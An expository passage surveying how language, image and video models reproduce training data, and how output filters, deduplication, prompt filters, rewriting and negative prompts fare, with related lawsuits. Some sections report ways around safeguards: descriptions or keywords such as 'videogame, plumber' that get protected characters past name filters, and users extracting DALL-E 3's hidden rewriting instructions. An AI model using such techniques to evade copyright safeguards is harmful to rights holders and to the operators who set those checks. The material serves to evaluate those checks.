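Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can meet the definition and still let a user recover its training data word for word. The limit applies to each answer separately, so every answer can reveal up to k bits. If k is 20, the definition alone wouldn't rule out recovering a whole novel of 600,000 bits in 30,000 answers. Cohen also showed that one of the algorithms from 2023 can output a whole work when the prompt contains only the work's ideas. These proofs use models designed to fail,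 and Cohen accepts that the method may work well in practice.

Cohen's alternative protects users who would have been unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example, can provide this protection if no more than one item in the data derives from any protected work, so the data couldn't include both an album cover and a parody of it. The guarantee also weakens as the number of protected works grows, and Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

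*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical version. It pairs a powerful model that may have memorized protected books with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the system blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the powerful model as it can within a budget that limits how far it moves from the small one. Any budget left over from easy tokens can be used later. If the prompt itself looks like memorized text, the system starts with a smaller budget, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

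The researchers tested continuations of 16 copyrighted novels that models had probably memorized. With Llama 3.1 70B as the powerful model, their method could remove at least 75% of the difference in copying between Llama and the safe model and still produce fluent text. At this level of protection, 53% of the factual claims in the biographies it generated were correct, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

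These measurements are stronger evidence than the formal guarantee, because the guarantee can be very loose. The experiments used budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token. If the small, safe model needs about 3 bits per token to predict a novel, a budget well above that would formally allow the system to recite it. The method also assumes that the small model's training data is free of protected text. It requires access to the powerful model's token probabilities, so a company can apply it to its own models, but an outsider usually can't add it to somebody else's chatbot.

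### What output filters cost

Strict filters often block text that nobody would call copying. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers in standard language tests for ten-token sequences that MemFree would block. They found at least one in 88.6% of summaries of American bills and 86.8% of summaries of scientific papers. Most of the blocks in the scientific summaries were probably false alarms, since the filter flagged 1.38% of their sequences and had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A larger filter would prevent most of these false alarms.

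The bills are harder to filter, because the filter flagged 3% of their sequences, including part of the name "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". If the filter blocks part of this name, the model can't write it correctly. BloomScrub handles names better, since the rewriting model can leave them unchanged, but the version that refuses to answer may then withhold the whole response. The filter can cause more problems in languages other than English, because GPT-Neo splits their words into more tokens and ten tokens may be only two or three words. In one Russian test, the filter would have blocked something in 99.6% of the answers.

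Like a ban on lyrics, these filters block lawful quotations. Some text is useful only as an exact copy. For example, a programmer who wants the GNU General Public License at the top of a file needs the full, exact text. An operator can leave such texts off the list, but someone must first decide which ones to exempt.

Simple lookups add little delay. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. Rewriting is slower, because the system has to finish an answer before checking it and may have to generate it again several times. The wait would be a nuisance in a chatbot that normally displays its words as it writes them, and unworkable in a code editor that needs suggestions almost immediately.

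A filter also can't detect copies of works missing from its index. The index for Copilot's filter leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Code that its owner deleted before the last refresh may be missing, even though the model could have memorized it years earlier.

Downloaded weights come without an output filter. A company that uses Llama 3.1 70B in a product has a reason to install one, since it could be sued over the output, but someone who wants the model to reproduce the first Harry Potter book does not.

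## Stable Diffusion: copies of training images

A text filter can look for a run of identical words, but there is no equivalent test for images. Saving a photograph as a compressed file slightly changes almost every pixel, while two unrelated photographs of a blue sky can be nearly identical. Researchers therefore use different definitions of a copy, and one team reported a rate about 60 times higher than another's for the same model version.

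Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator trained on captioned images from the web. The collection of images, LAION, is public, so researchers can compare the model's output with its training data.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps, following the user's prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, because many pictures fit a caption such as "a dog on a beach".

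If the training data pairs one picture with the same caption hundreds of times, only that picture fits the caption. The model learns to treat everything else as noise, so it moves towards the same picture from any random start. The way the model follows prompts makes this stronger. At each step it predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt).

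A common value for w is 7.5, so the caption's influence counts seven and a half times.

### 107 copies from 175 million pictures

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for near-exact copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, to find training images that closely resembled each other. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total.

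Since an ordinary prompt gives different pictures each time, the researchers flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. Many images shared only a grey background, so the program divided each one into 16 tiles and required every tile to match. The researchers then compared the flagged images with the training data, using the distance

√( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values at the same position in the two pictures, and d is the number of values. A picture counted as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale.

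By this rule, 94 images were copies. The researchers also checked the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye and found 13 more, for a total of 107. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Over half of the copies were photographs of a recognizable person, and others showed products, logos and posters.

The 107 copies amount to 0.03% of the captions, or about one in 3,300. The test required ten matches out of 500 attempts, so it would have missed any picture that appeared in fewer than 2% of them.

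Carlini and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model that was not public and had 2 billion weights, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. To save computing time, they used only the 1,000 most duplicated pictures, and Imagen reproduced 23 of them (2.3%). They conclude that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion, but the percentages are weak evidence for this. Stable Diffusion's 107 copies came from a test of its 350,000 most duplicated pictures, which should be harder to extract on average than the top 1,000. If all 107 came from its own top 1,000, its rate on that list would be 10.7%, higher than Imagen's.

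A test on unusual pictures supports the conclusion better. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training pictures that least resembled any others, even though none of the three had a duplicate in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training pictures.

### Looser matches in sampled captions

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted partial copies as well. They considered an image to contain copied content if any object in its foreground or background looked identical to one in a training image, apart from small changes such as cropping or flipping.

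They searched for such matches mainly with SSCD, a neural network other researchers had built to detect copied images. SSCD turns each picture into a list of numbers that changes little when someone crops or recolours the picture. The similarity between two lists gives a score, and the researchers found a lot of copying among images that scored above 0.5.

"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" tested Stable Diffusion by generating images from 9,000 randomly chosen LAION captions and searching 12 million training images for matches. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training image. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so a full search would probably have found more.

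None of the generated images matched the picture whose caption served as its prompt. The copied content came from other pictures, and sometimes a stock phrase triggered it. When a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the results showed the same sofa from the training data, with a different painting above it.

The sofa shows why the 1.88% is so much higher than Carlini's 0.03%. Suppose a caption produces the sofa in 100 of 500 images, each time under a different painting. Somepalli's method would count all 100 as matches, while Carlini's would count none because the tiles containing the painting differ. Somepalli's team also divided by the number of generated images, whereas Carlini's divided by the number of captions, each of which had 500 chances to produce a match. Carlini's team had chosen the pictures most likely to be reproduced, which should have raised its rate, so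 its much stricter definition of a match must explain most of the difference.

Neither rate describes ordinary use, because both teams took their prompts from the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared the results with about 400 million pictures, roughly 40% of the training data. About 1,200 images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5. One prompt, for a "flower made of fire", produced a close match to a picture of orchids by a named artist.

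The two versions were tested with different prompts and searched against different pictures, so the results don't show that version 2.1 copies less than version 1.4. Some of the 1,200 matches were false alarms, in which the two images shared only a simple texture.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested how well SSCD separates copies from coincidences. It compared the scores of 61 training pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to reproduce with scores from unrelated captions. The test failed to confirm 25 of the 61, each of which scored lower than at least one of the unrelated captions. A fixed threshold will therefore either miss some real copies or count some coincidences.

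### Repeated pictures and repeated captions

Repetition makes copying more likely in image models too, but the relationship is less simple than in language models. In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that a random training picture had an average of 11.6 duplicates in the collection they searched, while pictures that Stable Diffusion closely matched had an average of 34.1. But small models trained on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures also copied them, even though those collections were unlikely to contain duplicates. Training on a small collection has an effect similar to repetition because the model processes every picture many times.

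In their 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that captions also affected copying. They trained Stable Diffusion further on 10,000 LAION pictures, repeating some of them. When a repeated picture kept the same caption, copying increased. When each repeat had a differently worded caption, copying was much lower and fell as the number of repeats rose. The researchers compare a caption to a key that retrieves a particular picture from the model's memory. With 20 different captions for one picture, no single caption becomes strongly linked to it.

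Specific captions also lead to more copying. In tests on another collection, models copied least when every picture had the caption "An image" and most when each had its own accurate description. Captions of random words unique to each picture fell in between, so the link between caption and picture is stronger when the words fit.

The original Stable Diffusion, version 1.4, showed the same pattern. It closely copied some pictures that were heavily repeated in its training data, but only when the captions on the repeated copies were also similar.

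### Removing duplicates before training

OpenAI removed near-duplicate pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 after finding copies in the output of earlier internal models. OpenAI generated images from 50,000 training captions, sorted them by similarity to the original pictures, and checked the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly in the training data with the hands at different hours.

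OpenAI had too many images to compare every pair, so it sorted them into 1,024 groups of similar images and compared only those in the same group. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose two images had been sorted into different groups. Repeating the process with five different groupings raised the figure to 97%.

The cleaning removed almost a quarter of the training data. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, since many near-duplicates differed in useful ways, like the clocks. But people who compared the results slightly preferred images from the model trained on the cleaned data. When OpenAI repeated the test with 50,000 captions, it found no copies, even after comparing each image with the entire training set.

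Finding no copies in 50,000 images is consistent with a true copying rate of up to about 0.006%. The test also generated only one image per caption, so it would usually miss a training image that the model reproduces once in 50 attempts. The result shows that copying had become rare, but it doesn't rule out extracting a training image from DALL-E 2.

Deduplication helped much less in an experiment by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures. Diffusion models trained on it reproduced 1,280 of the pictures. After the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained the models, the count fell to 986. They expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on repetition.

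The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 later found some support for this, reported in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). They used SSCD to remove near-duplicates, then measured the effect on small models built for the purpose. Following Carlini's procedure, they took 350,000 heavily duplicated pictures and generated 500 images for each. The model trained without near-duplicates produced about a fifth as many likely copies as one trained with only exact duplicates removed. The test did not measure how often Stable Diffusion 3 itself copies training images.

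### Whether newer image models copy less

Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces near-exact copies of whole training images much less often than version 1.4. Researchers had usually attributed this to deduplication of the training data, but *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) attributes it to a change in how the model handles short prompts.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives every prompt 77 positions and fills unused ones by repeating the end-of-prompt marker. CLIP, which converts the prompt into numbers, learned to summarize the whole text at that marker. A short prompt therefore gives the image model dozens of near-copies of that summary, which strengthens the link between a caption and a memorized picture. Version 2.1 uses a neutral filler instead, apparently for unrelated reasons.

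Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably made version 1.4 reproduce a training picture. They changed parts of the converted prompt and used SSCD to compare each new image with the copy the model had originally produced. Blanking out the positions of the prompt's own words left an average similarity of 0.42, but blanking out the filler reduced it to 0.07. Replacing the filler with exclamation marks reduced it to 0.14, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary prompts.

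These experiments show that the filler matters a great deal in version 1.4. They don't show that deduplication was unimportant in version 2.1, because the developers changed both. The Stable Diffusion 3 team's two small models used version 2.1's design, presumably including its neutral filler, and removing near-duplicates still reduced likely copies fivefold, so both changes probably helped.

Partial copies have been harder to prevent. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template" copies, in which a model reproduces most of a training picture but varies part of it. For example, it might keep a sofa but change the painting above it. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, and found that newer systems produced template copies even when their developers had removed duplicate images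 from the training data.

*MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests, ranks later versions of Stable Diffusion as worse than earlier ones, with version 2 the worst of all the models tested. But its strongest results concern "concept-level" memorization, where an image shares its subject with a training picture without matching its pixels. This kind of memorization can increase while exact copying falls, since a better model will draw a famous painting more recognizably. Six open models also added "Getty Images" watermarks to their pictures, which is stronger evidence of copying because a watermark is a specific part of the training images.

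Research on Stable Diffusion's internal parts also links copying to an unusually strong response to the prompt. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, studied attention heads, the components through which words in the prompt influence parts of the picture. When the model reproduced a training picture, a few heads in the early layers responded far more strongly to the prompt than the rest. Weakening the three strongest heads in each of the first four layers substantially reduced copying, while weakening the three weakest made almost no difference.

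That makes these heads a good place to interrupt copying, but the picture may still be in the weights. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports evidence that pruning a model (deleting selected parts of it) can suppress copies without fully removing the images from its weights.

Repetition and specific captions have held up best among the proposed explanations, and *TACO* (2026) still lists both among the main causes. The work on filler and attention heads mostly explains how a caption retrieves a picture the model has already memorized.

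Much less is known about how often the newest image models copy. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another popular open model. Lian and colleagues still tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

Some newer image models predict a picture piece by piece, much as language models predict text, so researchers can run a version of the prefix test on them. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports that one such model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 training images when given part of each. An ordinary user who types a text prompt does not supply part of the image.

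### Video models

Video models are often trained on smaller datasets than image models, and *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) suggests that this may make them more likely to copy their training data. They can also copy movement, such as the way a particular person walks, even if the new video shows something else.

In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured copied content and copied movement separately. For content, they compared every frame of a generated video with every frame of a training video and kept the highest SSCD score, so one copied frame was enough to produce a high score. For movement, they compared how the pixels shifted over three consecutive pairs of frames, ignoring still scenes and simple camera pans.

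Four models that take text prompts were given captions from the 500 most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a public training collection. One of them, ModelScope, was built on Stable Diffusion, so it was also tested with captions known to make Stable Diffusion copy LAION pictures. RaMViD takes no prompt and was trained on UCF-101, a small collection of clips.

| Model | Training data searched | Videos with copied content | Videos with copied movement |
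|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| ModelScope | LAION pictures | 15.4% | – |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.0% | 23.8% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the prompts most likely to cause copying and set the SSCD threshold at 0.4, below the 0.5 that Somepalli's team used for images. The models are also old. But the LAION result shows that a video model can inherit memorized pictures from the image model it was built on, so cleaning only the video data would not remove them.

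Chen and colleagues also proposed a way to detect copying during generation. Their method measures how strongly the prompt changes the model's noise prediction, since the change is usually much larger for memorized material. After one step, which took 0.7 seconds, a video with copied content scored higher than one without it 89% of the time. Averaging over all 50 steps raised this to 98%, but by then the video was finished. A service could use the early score to stop a suspicious video and ask the user for a different prompt, without needing a list of protected works.

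Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't prevent copying from a protected picture that the user supplies. Many video tools animate an uploaded image, and *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) distinguishes copying that image from copying the training data. If somebody uploads a film still and asks the model to animate it, the result may closely match the film even if the model never trained on it. To catch this, the operator would have to check the uploaded image or the finished video.

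## Blocked and rewritten prompts in image and video generators

Someone who wants a picture of Super Mario will usually type "Mario", so an operator can check the prompt for that name before the model generates an image.

A model trained on pictures of Mario in many poses can easily draw him in a new one without copying any particular training image. This isn't memorization, but copyright protects characters as well as individual pictures. In February 2024, a Chinese court held an image service liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Deduplicating the training data does little to keep a model from reproducing a character, since two drawings of Mario in different poses aren't duplicates.

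### Word lists, classifiers and rewriting

The simplest filter refuses any request that contains a name on a blocked list. This takes little computation and is predictable, but it can't distinguish lawful uses of a name from unlawful ones. For example, the name "Mickey Mouse" applies both to the earliest versions of the character, which are out of copyright in the United States, and to later versions that are still protected there.

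A request classifier, like those for song lyrics, judges the whole request and can catch a character the user describes without naming. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two such classifiers. One used a language model to judge whether the request resembled any copyrighted character. The other compared the request with a database of character descriptions and flagged close matches. On 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts, the language model caught 93.7% of the characters and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The database method did slightly worse on both measures.

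The third kind of filter rewrites the request. In OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's words into a more detailed prompt and passes it to the image model. Users have got the system to reveal what appear to be its instructions for this step. Under these instructions, the language model should replace the name of any artist active after 1912 with three adjectives describing the artist's style, and leave out the names of real people. The user gets an image instead of a refusal, but it may not be the image they wanted.

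Wrongly flagging a request therefore does less harm if the operator rewrites flagged requests instead of blocking them. Suppose one request in 100 describes a protected character. In 10,000 requests, the language-model classifier would catch 94 of the 100 descriptions and wrongly flag about 330 other requests. Blocking would leave the people who made those 330 requests with no picture, while rewriting would give them a slightly different one, and they may not notice the change.

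Companies disclose little about which filters they use. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, found that OpenAI's safety document for DALL-E 3 lists five measures but mentions intellectual property only under prompt rewriting. Google says it checks both the prompt and the generated image for celebrities.

### Fifty characters, named and described

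He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and SpongeBob. They tested four open image models, DALL-E 3, and the open video model VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, one of the open image models.

The researchers used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to check thousands of pictures for copyrighted characters. On a sample of 200 pictures, its answers matched the majority of six human judges, all researchers on the study, 82.5% of the time.

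When the prompt was just the character's name, Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters recognizably. The other open models drew between 25 and 34.

The researchers then left the characters' names out of the prompts. They had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of about 60 words for each character, and ranked them by how close they were to the character's name in the image model's numerical representation of text. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters (48%), and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16.

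If a 60-word description of Mario asks for a red cap, blue overalls and a bushy moustache, some of the likeness comes from the user. Results from a few keywords are better evidence of what the model had learned. The researchers took words that often appear beside a character's name in the captions of LAION, Stable Diffusion's training collection. Five such words per character worked almost as well as the long descriptions, and 20 worked better. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently, though they don't mention his clothes, his face or Nintendo.

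Misspelling a character's name, an obvious way around a word list, rarely got Playground to draw the character. When the researchers changed one random letter in each name, the model drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three changes it drew only one. A misspelled name may get past the list but fail to make the image model produce the character. This protection could fail in a product that rewrites requests with a language model, which may well correct the spelling.

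DALL-E 3 refused requests that named the characters, but 60-word descriptions still got some through both its name check and its rewriting step.

### Rewriting combined with negative prompts

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders switch its prompt rewriting on and off, so He and colleagues built their own version. They gave GPT-4 an adapted copy of the DALL-E instructions, which told it to describe "a specific different character", and sent the rewritten prompts to Playground.

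Rewriting reduced the number of recognizable characters from about 30 to 14. It didn't do better because the language model could remove a character's name and keep nearly all of the description. One rewritten prompt for Mario asked for a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. Across all the characters, the rewritten prompts that still produced a recognizable character contained more of the LAION keywords than those that didn't.

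The researchers then added negative prompts, which tell an image model what to avoid. In the formula by which a diffusion model exaggerates the prompt's influence, the prediction with the negative prompt replaces the one without any prompt:

prediction = with negative prompt + w × (with prompt − with negative prompt).

Each generation step moves the image away from what the negative prompt describes. Because this happens during generation, it isn't itself a prompt filter, but it depends on one because the operator has to identify which character to avoid.

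The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground drew recognizably, averaged over three runs. Five of the ten keywords came from the LAION captions, and the other five were chosen for their closeness to the name.

| Negative prompt | Request is the character's name | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
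| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" didn't help, probably because few captions use it and the model was trained on captions, not on information about ownership. Negative prompts containing the character's name helped somewhat, but they failed when the prompt asked for that character by name. Combining negative prompts with prompt rewriting worked much better than either method alone.

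The full combination also gave users roughly what they had asked for. Another model estimated how likely each picture was to show the general subject, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey. The average was 0.75 for plain requests and 0.81 with the combination, perhaps because the rewritten prompts contained more detail.

The combination reduced the count to between two and five characters on the other open image models, but only from 28 to 11 on VideoFusion. The judge's answers differ from people's on a sixth of pictures, so it can't reliably distinguish a count of two characters from a count of five, but its errors can't explain a fall from 30 to four.

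In all these tests, the researchers assumed that the operator already knew which character to avoid. That is easy when the user names the character. When the user described the character instead and the researchers put the right name in the negative prompt, the count fell from 21 to about 10. A real system would first have to identify the character from the description, and would sometimes fail. The classifiers' high scores came from full descriptions, which are much easier to recognize than two words like "videogame, plumber".

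A simpler approach is to instruct the image model directly. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) describes a model that copied a character when given a basic prompt, but not when the prompt also told it to be creative and avoid infringing copyright. System instructions have worked poorly with text models, so I would want more than single examples before relying on this.

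### Fourteen image generators in 2026

Hoag and colleagues at Sony, which has many characters of its own to protect, ran a larger test in March 2026. They sent 1,809 prompts to each of 14 image generators, three open-weight and 11 commercial. The prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. A third of the prompts included the subject's name, and the rest only described the subject or listed keywords.

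The open-weight models refused nothing. The commercial products all refused something, but the rates varied enormously:

| Generator | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% |
| OpenAI DALL-E 3 | 11% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% |
| Stability AI's three products | about 1% each |

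The three strictest products refused about 80% of prompts that gave a name. Most of the prompts they didn't refuse were for logos, which they hardly ever blocked, so they refused almost every character and celebrity requested by name. Adding a long description after the name, a known trick for evading filters, didn't get more requests through.

Generators were much less likely to refuse requests that used a description instead of a name. Across all 14 generators, only 7–8% of described requests were refused, and 27–28% produced something recognizable, compared with about half of named requests. On the three strictest products, named and described requests produced recognizable results at similar rates, as one would expect if a name filter works well and descriptions get around it.

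Every generator produced recognizable characters, celebrities or logos in more than 10% of attempts, and six of the 14 did so in more than 40%. The exact percentages are uncertain because Hoag and colleagues used an open-weight model to classify what was recognizable. On a labelled set that was nearly half positive, the model was right only 67.7% of the time and tended to flag protected material where there was none. The refusal rates don't depend on that model because they come from the products' error codes.

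Those codes don't show which safeguard acted. A product that refuses a description may have detected the character in the request, or it may have generated the image, checked it and discarded it. Titan refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones. Either safeguard could explain the increase, because a longer description gives a request classifier more to detect and the image model more to draw.

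### Can a filter on requests be enough?

*AMCR* (2025) argues that prompt filters often fall short because users can ask indirectly. What a model copies depends on what it has learned, and a prompt can lead it to copy a work without naming that work, so checking the prompt alone will miss some copies. The paper proposes checking both the prompt and the generated image.

A model can usually reproduce a character only if it saw that character in training. A model that has never seen Mario won't produce him from the prompt "videogame, plumber". But a user can also supply the likeness, through a very detailed description or an uploaded picture, and the result then depends less on the model's training. A request filter could inspect what the user supplied in such cases, but that doesn't show that request filters work in general.

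There is strong evidence for the second premise, that a generator can produce material its prompt doesn't name. Tests by He and colleagues confirmed this with a few keywords, and Hoag and colleagues confirmed it with commercial products two years later. Generators can also copy training images this way. About a fifth of the pictures Stable Diffusion made for "Canvas Wall Art Print" prompts contained a sofa copied from its training data, though the prompts didn't mention one.

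It doesn't follow quite so directly that every request filter must miss something, because a request can identify a work without naming it. A good classifier will recognize a tall Amazon with a golden lasso as Wonder Woman. Showing that every filter must miss something requires requests that give no usable warning, such as the one that produces the sofa. An operator who knew about it could add "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a list, but would then refuse or alter the four fifths of pictures that don't contain the sofa. The result also depends on random noise, so the same request can be harmless on one attempt and produce a copy on the next. A check on the picture can tell these attempts apart if the operator knows what to look for, but a check on the request can't.

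The argument shows that some copies will get through, but not how many. Blocking the most common requests may be enough to make copying rare, even if the filter misses others.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 pictures of protected characters a day, 900 from prompts that name the character and 100 from prompts that only describe it. A word list that blocks 95% of the named prompts leaves 45 of those pictures and all 100 of the others, a reduction of 85.5%. If only half of the pictures had come from named prompts, the reduction would be 47.5%. Some blocked users will also try again with a description. If half of the 855 users blocked in the first case do so and 30% of them succeed, they add about 128 pictures, and the reduction is 73%.

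I find the reply convincing for operators who want to reduce the rate, since most people who want Mario presumably ask for him by name. But the size of the benefit depends on how people phrase their requests, which the tests don't measure. In Hoag's benchmark, two thirds of the prompts deliberately avoided the name. The reply is also less useful to a studio that wants no pictures of its characters at all, or to a user who types two innocent words and publishes the result without recognizing the character.

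### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Blocked prompts helped to end part of Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, claimed, among other things, that the model's output copied its pictures. By the trial in June 2025, Getty was relying on 13 copyright works, down from 17, because of problems proving who owned the rights, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims in first of its kind*, an account by Bird & Bird, the firm that represented Stability.

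Getty dropped its claim over the model's outputs just before closing submissions in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The High Court of Justice's judgment of November 4, 2025, records that Stability had blocked the prompts said to have produced the infringing pictures. Getty accepted that this had "substantially achieved" what it could have won on that claim.

The court never decided whether the pictures infringed copyright, or whether other prompts would produce them, so the case doesn't show that prompt filters work. Stability had blocked the specific prompts in evidence, which is about the easiest task for a filter. A slightly different prompt might still have produced the pictures, and Stability can't block anything on copies of the model that people run on their own computers.

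The blocking was only one of Getty's reasons for abandoning the claims. In a letter of June 20, 2025, Getty attributed its decision to "the impact of oral evidence". The judge quoted the letter when she dismissed the claims in December 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She required the order to state the circumstances, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on the claims. By then Stability had retired all the relevant models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a rights holder in another case may have more reason to pursue such a claim.

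Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, with the court finding some limited, historic infringement in Stable Diffusion's output, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Getty had complained that the model produced images with Getty watermarks in what it called normal use. A list of forbidden requests would be poorly suited to stopping this kind of copying too, because someone who asks for a photograph of a football match isn't asking for a watermark.

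The court rejected Getty's claim that the model itself was an infringing copy, but gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty took the claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the hearing).

### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in California in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Warner Bros. sued in September. In their complaint, Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney already had technical measures against violence and nudity and could have used similar ones to protect their characters. Midjourney argues that training on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use.

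Sizov (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, says they want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not shut it down. Effective filters could prevent much of that copying. But a filter that blocked "Darth Vader" and let through "tall villain in a black helmet and cape" would give the studios only part of what they want.

The studios can argue that an output shows Darth Vader without matching it to a particular training image, but they may soon be able to look for matches. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreed procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)). Experts could use that data to distinguish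 copies of film stills from new drawings of the same characters.

In June 2026, the court ordered the studios to give Midjourney some information about their own use of AI, but rejected the company's broader requests (Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney is trying to widen the order. It also wants every prompt the studios entered into Midjourney and every picture it returned, including those that didn't show a protected character. Like the failed prompts in the lyrics case against Anthropic, these would show how many attempts the studios needed to produce their examples.

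The parties also dispute whether Midjourney is liable for what its users do. Midjourney relies on a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If that is the test, a court might well ask what Midjourney did to discourage requests for infringing images.

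### Sora 2 and other video generators

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, and at first expected rights holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. Users quickly filled the app with famous cartoon characters. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get finer control, closer to an opt-in system, and warned that some videos that should be blocked would still get through.

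An opt-in rule means the filter has to block far more characters, because every character is forbidden until its owner agrees. The rule doesn't make it easier to recognize a character that the prompt doesn't name. VideoFusion's results suggest that video may also be harder to protect than still images, though that model is much older and weaker than Sora 2.

Disney has also sent a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, over its video generator Seedance 2.0. Hoag and colleagues list this as a current dispute over the unauthorized use of Disney, *Star Wars* and Marvel characters.

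## Personal data: names, addresses and other private details

A few words of personal data can do harm, whereas a passage copied from a novel has to be fairly long before it harms the author. A home address or a diagnosis next to somebody's name can lead to harassment or fraud, and the standard prefix test can easily miss such short details because it looks for 50 matching tokens.

Private details also tend to be rare. A phone number may appear on a single web page, where deduplication will leave it.

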